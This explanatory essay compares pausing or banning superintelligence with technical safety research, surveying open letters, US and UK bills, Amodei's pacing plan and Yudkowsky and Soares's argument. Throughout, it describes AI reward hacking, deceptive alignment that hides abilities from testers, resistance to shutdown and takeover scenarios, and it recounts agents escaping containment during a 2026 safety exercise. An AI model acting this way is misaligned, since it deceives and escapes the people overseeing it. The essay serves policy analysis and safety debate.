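# Not building dangerous AI, compared with technical safety research

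## The two strategies and the dispute between them

Superintelligence means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. No such system exists yet, but several companies aim to build one. Some people who expect it to end in catastrophe want nobody to build it, at least for now. Others would build it, or assume somebody will, and rely on technical research to make it safe. People who broadly agree about the danger have argued over these strategies since at least 2000.

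Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. A misaligned system can still be under human control. For example, a chatbot that produces abuse when its owner wanted politeness is misaligned, but the owner can switch it off.

### How a system nobody meant to be harmful could become dangerous

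Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. A program adjusts the system's internal connections an enormous number of times, in whatever direction improves the system's score. The resulting system performs well, but its developers don't know in much detail how. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, guesses that many people assume the opposite and might worry more if they knew.

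The problem arises when an AI system can score well without doing what its designers intended. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent learned to circle a single area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line. The designers had meant the points to represent progress in the race. This behavior is harmless in a game, but a well-known thought experiment imagines the same problem in a very capable system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Money, influence and raw materials help with that goal, as they do with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them and to keep people from interfering. It eventually takes the resources that people need to live, even though nobody asked it to cause harm.

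A worse version is deceptive alignment, in which the system behaves well during testing and differently once it has enough power to resist correction. Ordinary tests are a poor guard against this because a deceptive system and an aligned one would both pass them.

There is also a route with no seizure of power in it. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage in which people hand machines one decision after another, simply because the machines decide better, until society has become too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. (The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as Joy discovered to his discomfort on turning the page.)

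The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt most of this argument, but they give a useful outline of it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In their outline, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and power leads to loss of control. Alignment research addresses the second step by trying to make powerful systems act as people wish. Narayanan and Kapoor would address the first by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Restraint acts before either step by limiting capability itself.

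### Two strategies, four positions

Restraint here means deliberately not building some AI systems, either temporarily or permanently. It ranges from pacing, which slows development without stopping it, to a legal ban. Grace includes three things in slowing AI down: less progress overall, for instance because funding falls; a shift of people and money from riskier to safer work; and a halt to particular categories of system until there is strong confidence in their safety.

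Technical safety research is work on making AI systems safe and showing that they are. It includes alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation, monitoring and security.

A government or company could pursue both strategies, either one alone, or neither, and each of these four positions has supporters. For example, a government could stop the training of the largest models while spending heavily on interpretability, and a company could race to build them without doing any safety research.

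Joy put restraint first because he thought technical defences would come too late and bring dangers of their own. The best-known advocates of restraint today are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. On the research-first side, Grace quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought regulation to slow AI research would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would do damage by leading AI researchers to see safety researchers as enemies.

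Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supports both strategies. He signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that scientists must determine how to design AI systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Narayanan and Kapoor think neither strategy is needed to prevent catastrophe, because keeping AI under control requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. They still value safety research as ordinary engineering that makes accidents rarer.

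### From relinquishment to prohibition

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published his essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

Joy considered technical defences, which he called shields, and rejected them. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself. He thought shields against robots or engineered organisms had the same defect and would not arrive in time anyway. That left relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order "to limit development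 of the technologies that are too dangerous". As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons of its own accord. He thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but not impossible.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Much of the later dispute follows these lines, but only part of Joy's case applies to it. Joy wanted to limit knowledge, while later campaigners mostly want to limit particular systems. The shields he dismissed were defences against dangerous machines already at large, whereas alignment research is supposed to produce machines that people need no defence against.

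According to Grace, people who feared extinction from AI at the time mostly ignored or dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. This was partly because they thought careful countries and companies would slow down and reckless ones would win, partly because coordinating the whole world looked hopeless, and partly because asking for a slowdown felt like betraying friends who worked at AI companies. Grace suspects some less respectable motives too, such as not wanting to look like Luddites, and reports something close to a taboo on the subject. She was describing her own corner of the field, and she allowed that some forms of slowing had received serious attention under other names.

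Grace's main charge was that people were ambitious about alignment, however difficult it was, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason to drop the subject. In her parody of the conversation, one group spends fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, gives up, and then calls it delusional to think of coordinating large numbers of people. Those who favor research first can reply that a small group can do research on its own, whereas restraint needs the consent of people who do not share the fear. This reply is weaker than it looks, because their plan was to build a safe system before anyone else built a dangerous one, and that also depends on what everyone else does. Grace shows that the idea of a slowdown was dismissed too quickly. She did not claim that one would succeed, only that the first guess about whether to try should be a strong "probably".

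Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea into the newspapers. This open letter of 22 March, which has gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The letter also asked for public funding of technical safety research, which puts it closer to Bengio's position than to Joy's. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not ask for a stop to all AI research or to products already on the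 market.

The six months requested in the pause letter ran out in September 2023, and in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) the signatories had moved on to asking for laws. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from the same year, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposes no remedy, so people on either side of the dispute about restraint could sign it.

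On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which goes much further than the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatures at over 50,000 and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count has since passed 134,000.

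Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, told the institute that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A legal prohibition with no end date and two demanding conditions for lifting it is a ban as most people use the word, though Russell is right that the conditions could in principle be met. The statement does not specify who would decide whether they had been met.

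The letter also does not define superintelligence. The institute's announcement describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system might meet the institute's description years before it met Bloomberg's. This vagueness does little harm in an open letter, but legislators have since drafted bills to ban superintelligence, and a law must specify which systems it covers.

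### The argument for restraint

Behind the letters and essays there is a common argument, which rests on five premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, or something near enough to it, and such a system is dangerous by default.
2. Safety methods will not be ready in time, or nobody will be able to know that they are.
3. The main actors, meaning the leading AI companies and the governments with power over them, could come to hold back.
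4. Outsiders could check that a halt was holding.
5. The delay is worth its cost.

The premises that AI is dangerous and that safety methods aren't ready are meant to show that building it is a bad bet, while those about cooperation and checking are meant to show that not building it is feasible. The argument also includes a premise about what would be lost by not building AI, because a feasible way of avoiding a danger can still sacrifice too much. For example, AI might cure diseases that are killing people now.

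People who favor putting research first reject different premises of the argument for not building dangerous AI. An optimist thinks that safety methods will be ready and sees no reason to stop. Somebody like Byrnes may fully accept that the danger is real but think that no government will agree to slow down, which leaves research as the only option, however poor its odds.

The words "able to know" in the premise about readiness are important because a safety method might work without anyone being able to demonstrate that it does. A developer relying on it would then be gambling, even if the system happened to be safe. The demand for scientific consensus in the 2025 statement is meant to address this problem.

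How strong the premises need to be depends on the kind of restraint. A six-month pause does little harm, and anyone who cheats gains little. A ban that might last for decades needs inspection that works for decades, and the losses from delay keep growing. Grace also warns against treating finite quantities as zero, as when people count a delay as no delay because it cannot last forever, or call a rule worthless because it would miss some dangerous projects.

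### Doubts that the danger is real

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument at its first premise, and not because they think AI unimportant. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably go on rising indefinitely. (In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, since the word "normal" may have misled some readers.)

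They find the idea of superintelligence confused. They argue that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, and that what matters for control is power, which people have always gained from their tools. An AI system should therefore be compared with a person who has AI to help. They think human limits let a machine pull far ahead in few real tasks, and that chess is a misleading exception. They expected no such gap in forecasting geopolitical events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. They meant these as predictions that could count against their view, although the condition that people act against their own interests is demanding. They discount experiments in which people give up a small bonus to charity, because people give to charity anyway.

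They also expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. Factory owners took nearly forty years to gain much productivity from electric dynamos because they had to redesign their factories. Institutions also hold back after failures like that of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which did well in internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

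They use this to answer the paperclip story. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners shut it down and redesign it. A system gets to make consequential decisions only after it has done well with less consequential ones, so one that interprets orders absurdly literally never gets access to the world's resources. Monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can access would add further protection.

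The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On intelligence, they argue that a concept can be unclear in close cases and still be clear at the extremes. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. On speed, they say that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. Good AI tools for predicting sepsis still did not exist, yet in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. That figure is good evidence that doctors adopted AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that they gave it power, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for red flags in a treatment plan still makes the decision.

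The reply has more force when it turns to the AI companies themselves, which are expert users of their own models and already apply them to AI research. The forecasters expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with people doing less and less of the work, to begin within two to ten years of their writing in 2025. If they are right, a dangerous system could exist inside a company before any hospital or court had adopted it, and slow adoption elsewhere would protect nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to grow gradually. The forecasters do not predict a sudden jump either; they predict a continuous curve that is extremely steep. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection: gradual effects at the start do not show that a technology is like earlier ones. (Its author thinks that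 Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct all the same.)

Deceptive alignment is the harder case for the sceptics, since a deceptive system would pass the early tests meant to weed out bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem that favours defenders, because developers can examine a system's internals and better AI also improves detection. They may be right, but this is a forecast that technical safety research will succeed, so their position relies on that research more than the word "neither" suggests.

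Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large, and the AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that precautions do harm if the risk is zero. Restricting powerful AI to a few people or organisations might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and they think powerful people and organisations are far more likely to abuse AI than a machine is to get out of control. They therefore reject nonproliferation and favour resilience, meaning steps taken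 now that leave society better able to cope with unforeseen developments.

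## What would not be built

In September 2026, calls for restraint moved from open letters to draft laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States on 3 September, and the British MP Alex Sobel introduced one in the United Kingdom five days later. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking for slower progress but not a stop. These proposals differ on what would be left unbuilt, at least for a while.

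### Pacing, pause and ban

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. That leaves open how much time is adequate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, gave a definition that is easier to check. They define pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or in the whole world, build AI above a specified level of capability, so a measure that doesn't change that date doesn't count as pacing.

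Withholding finished models from the public fails this test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also distinguishes limits on computing power or automated research, which slow the growth of capabilities, from release delays, during which a company can keep building at full speed. If the worst danger arises inside AI companies, delaying releases does little to reduce it.

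In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is the most concrete. Companies can now use a new model to develop the next one as soon as the new model is ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei would make them wait 60 to 90 days first, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait required by law.

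This would probably gain less time than Amodei wants. In September he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are presumably longer than the waits because the wait applies to every new model. These numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but the delays are short for a simple reason. Research continues during each wait with the best older model, which is only slightly worse.

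A pause stops an activity outright until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. Sanders and Casar's bill includes one alongside its ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition concerns institutions rather than the state of safety research, so an efficient government could meet it within months, before anyone had learned how to align a superintelligence. A reluctant government could prolong the pause for years by not staffing the regulator.

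Sanders had already tried to pause the construction of new data centers, an input to AI. His bill of 25 March 2026, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee, would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which that law must also expressly end the moratorium, so the moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing. The accompanying document, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence in support of the bill.

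In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

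The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar set none, so only another law could lift theirs.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 60 to 90 days per model | The period runs out |
| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | As long as talks with China take | A deal to slow down, or the failure of the talks |
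| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of advanced AI | No fixed length | A new regulator has rules and reviews in place |
| Sanders's data center moratorium | Construction of new AI data centers | No fixed length | A later law that expressly ends it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No fixed length | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
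| Sanders and Casar's ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing short of repeal |

### What the American bill would prohibit

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By 23 September, the definition covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

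The earlier wording might have outlawed products already on sale, because current models write software, translate and draft contracts about as well as many professionals. The later wording probably avoids that, but it doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. A system could beat the average person in most domains long before it beat the best specialist in each. It is also unclear how a court would divide human ability into domains and count them.

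Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government, even if it isn't better than people at most things. This criterion is closer to what advocates of a ban fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly. Evaluators would have to measure abilities that might contribute to a takeover, such as hacking and deception, and then judge whether they would together be enough for one.

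It is unclear how the bill would treat other dangerous abilities. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those that nobody may develop. In the summary, however, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which would allow a developer to train a model first and repair it later. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That would work only if somebody noticed the system in time and could still switch it off, which people worried about loss of control doubt.

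The bill also addresses AI that builds AI. Casar said it would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he called recursive self-improvement a critical target. Amodei is closer to Casar on this than their public positions suggest. In his November essay he called it dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. They disagree about research in which people still take part, and whether Casar's description covers that research depends on what "instead of humans" means. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. An engineer who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them is involved in some sense, but lawmakers would have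 to decide whether that is enough.

Individuals who tried to violate or get around the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The day before they introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that he had also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence"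 with "super intelligence" in government documents, apparently without knowing that the term already had its own meaning. A ban on superintelligence would be hard to interpret if the government used the word for all AI.

Sobel's bill in Britain has the same aim as the American one. A bill from an individual MP seldom becomes law without the government's support, so the main effect of Sobel's may be to put the subject before Parliament. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has drafted its own law.

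### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states is an objection to stopping alone. If China stopped too, that objection would disappear, and Amodei's case for building would have to rest on the benefits and his confidence about safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause by everyone. Thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is a fair complaint, because the company's promise to stop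 is useful only if it can recognize when it should.

Anthropic sounded more open to a pause in June. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes an Anthropic founder saying it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Wanting the option is consistent with not wanting to use it yet. It is harder to reconcile with calling the option infeasible, unless the point is that somebody should work on making it feasible.

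Sanders answered the case for pacing by saying that a driver heading for a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal" but brakes. Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot, meaning an accident bad enough to alarm people but not bad enough to wipe them out. Casar wants Congress to immediately ban systems too powerful to control. In their view, slowing down leaves the danger in place because the companies would still build the same system.

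Sanders's cliff comparison assumes that arriving later doesn't reduce the danger, which is the point in dispute. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how developers build the system and that they can make it very small. If he is right, a year of good safety research reduces the danger. If alignment is decades away, a year changes little and Sanders's comparison is about right. Lifland accepts that time is useful but expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the plan can't work without an international agreement.

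Another objection applies to both camps. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained to Freedom Bunker's readers that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects rules aimed at large laboratories to help those laboratories shut out competitors. His complaint resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power, and it applies more strongly to a ban, because one department would decide what anybody may build.

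### Three ways to draw the line

A law can define the AI it prohibits by the compute used to train it, by what it can do, or by what people do with it.

Training compute is the easiest to know in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below 10^25, the reported threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause, although neither their summary nor their press release gives a number. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, Senator Josh Hawley's bill to create a federal testing program sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Congress could approve a different definition later, which is sensible because better training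 methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Defining the line by capability gets closer to the actual danger, but developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a ban on development would require them to predict whether they were about to break the law. Specific abilities are at least easier to test for than superintelligence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes an earlier proposal by Amodei, from June 2026, to have independent testers examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

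Under the waiting period, a company may own a new model but may not yet use it for certain work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), describes a version detailed enough to enforce. A developer saves a copy of the model during training, called a checkpoint, and files a short digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Training can continue in the meantime. annawang considered blocking that too, but feared that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that better methods would accumulate unused until training resumed.

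The activity rule needs a boundary between safety work and work on capabilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this boundary for itself, since its own 14-day wait exempts alignment and security research. Even an honest outsider would find the boundary difficult to draw, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning might make that model safer and also make the next one better at reasoning.

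Four kinds of system show where these lines break down.

Suppose a small company trains a model on biological data and it turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A compute threshold would miss this model, and so would a definition of superintelligence that requires better-than-human performance in most domains, because the model may be useless at everything else. The clause on disempowering humanity might apply, but under the sponsors' first summary, the system must be able to "plan and execute" this, and the model needs a person with a laboratory. Amodei's June proposal includes a test for biological weapons, but it imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, so the small company could escape it. A rule against specific activities works better here. Common Dreams reports that the Sanders and Casar bill prohibits using AI to design biological weapons. But if the company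 has already published the model, the police may learn of the crime only after someone has used the model that way.

A system made of many modest agents causes a different problem, because every agent could run on a model below the threshold, and running more copies adds nothing to the compute used in training. Tests of a single copy might also find nothing alarming. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in the summer of 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents were not modest, but they show that a group can behave in ways that are easy to miss when testers look at one agent. A capability definition could cover such a group, but the law would need to say that the whole group counts as one "system". annawang mentions swarms as a reason to lengthen the waiting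 period over time, because such problems take longer to find.

Sometimes nobody finds a dangerous ability until after training. Under a capability ban, the developer has by then already built an illegal system. Sanders and Casar's first summary goes further and includes a system that people could "easily" modify to have the prohibited abilities, which is sensible, since a little extra training can bring out something that earlier tests missed. But if finding the ability exposes the company to dissolution and its staff to prison, they have a reason not to look very hard. A law could protect developers who report promptly and lock the model away, but it would need to do so clearly. A waiting period handles this case better, because testers get time with the model before anybody relies on it. However, it only helps with abilities that they can find within the period, and a deceptive model may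 hide its abilities for longer.

The last case is a harmless large model, such as a weather forecaster that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train and can only forecast the weather. A compute threshold would cover it, but a capability definition or a rule about AI research would not. If crossing the threshold leads to a review, the developer loses some time, whereas a permanent ban would deprive people of better forecasts with no gain in safety. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for a pause or an inspection but a poor basis for a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar seem to have recognized this, if the reported threshold is right, because they would use compute to decide which models must wait and capability to decide which ones nobody may ever build.

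## Whether safety methods can be ready in time

If a company could build a superintelligence safely, and could show beforehand that it was safe, there would be little reason to prohibit it. The Statement on Superintelligence allows for this, since scientific consensus on safety is one of its conditions for lifting the ban. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether technical safety research can make this possible before somebody builds a superintelligence.

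### What the research must deliver

Researchers need a method that works on AI systems more capable than any they have been able to test, and they need evidence that it works before anyone switches such a system on. Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the other. A company might train models that are honest, yet get the same test results as if it had only taught them to seem honest to testers. Another company might have excellent evidence about its current model, but use a method that stops working on the next one.

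*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how far people can observe and test them. Engineers can measure a simple machine directly. They can also test today's AI models, but not in every situation the models will meet. Regulators often judge a machine before it is built, such as a new type of reactor, because they have mature theory and know how earlier machines behaved. A superintelligence would have no predecessors of its kind and no mature theory, so people could check only the quality of the reasoning about it, as peer reviewers do. Evidence that a safety method works is therefore harder to get than a method that works, since a method can work by luck.

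### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present techniques for building AI will end in disaster. They start from the fact that developers grow AI models rather than design them, so nobody can look up a model's goals among its billions of numbers.

Training doesn't determine those goals either, because it rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments by Lauro Langosco and others with a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, an AI agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run to the far end anyway. Unlike in the boat race described earlier, the researchers had rewarded the right thing, but the agent still learned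 a different goal.

As in the paperclip story, a system with goals of its own has reasons to gather resources and resist correction. Researchers can only practice on systems too weak to overpower people, but their method must work the first time they use it on a system strong enough to do so. If it fails, nobody will be able to try again. Aircraft became safe because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't learn this way from the most important failure, in which an AI overpowers them.

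Barrett and colleagues recast the book as a structured risk argument that holds only if all four of its claims are true. They did this to test their method of analysis on a hard case, so the result is a sketch and doesn't settle whether the book is right.

| Claim | What it means | Where the support is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Present techniques lead to superintelligence, with no barrier on the way | Capability has grown with compute and data so far, but the trend may not continue all the way |
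| Unaligned | The resulting system seeks power, and nothing in its goals protects human survival | Experiments like CoinRun used narrow systems, and researchers dispute whether the results apply to language models |
| Overpowers | The system escapes containment and gains a decisive advantage over people | The evidence includes analyses of how an AI could use computers, money and human helpers, which are not peer reviewed |
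| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the system hides its misalignment until people have lost control | Models do show awareness of their situation, but the claim that they would hide rests mainly on logic |

Because all four claims must be true, moderate doubts add up. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is far below the certainty in the book's title, but it is still an enormous risk of extinction. For comparison, a worked example in the same paper, about a fictional maker of factory robots, uses a safety target of 1 in 10,000. To justify building a superintelligence, a developer would have to show that at least one of the four claims is almost certainly false.

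The book's argument also has limits that the table doesn't show. It covers only systems built with present techniques, so it would not automatically apply to the kind that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in July 2026, an honest predictor with no stake in what happens. Even if all four claims are true, the case for a treaty depends on two more: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that it must come now. Barrett and colleagues find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two far less fully than for the first four.

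### What each model can teach about the next

Amodei and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, are among those who reply that capability rises gradually. If they are right, there is no single first attempt, because each model is only somewhat more capable than the last and developers apply what they learn from its failures to the next one. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise anyone facing an unprecedented system to proceed in steps, so that each decision concerns something close to what people have already tested.

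Gradual progress lets researchers learn from each model's failures, so they may not have to prepare for years and then succeed on the first try. A model slightly better at hacking than its predecessor will probably fail in ways that its developers have mostly seen before. But a small increase in capability can make the consequences of failure much worse. Owners can switch off and repair a model that falls just short of being able to resist them, but they can't do this once a slightly more capable model is able to resist. Somebody will train the first such model, perhaps without knowing it.

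Developers can learn from a fault only if it appears in a model too weak to do irreparable harm and they notice it. They then need to find a remedy before the next model arrives, and the remedy has to work on that model too. Deceptive alignment is so worrying because it stops developers from noticing faults. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time between models, possibly so much that no one could study one before the next was finished.

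### Automated safety research

The most encouraging evidence concerns faults that researchers already know about. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research fixes for ten such faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving up the truth to agree with the user) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, then proposed and tried ways to train a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

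Every fault had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for the agents to improve on. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is calculated by multiplying the shares together, so one zero makes it zero, and an agent couldn't do well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

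For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the team applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Almost all the results also improved in longer simulated conversations with an automated auditor. But improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests.

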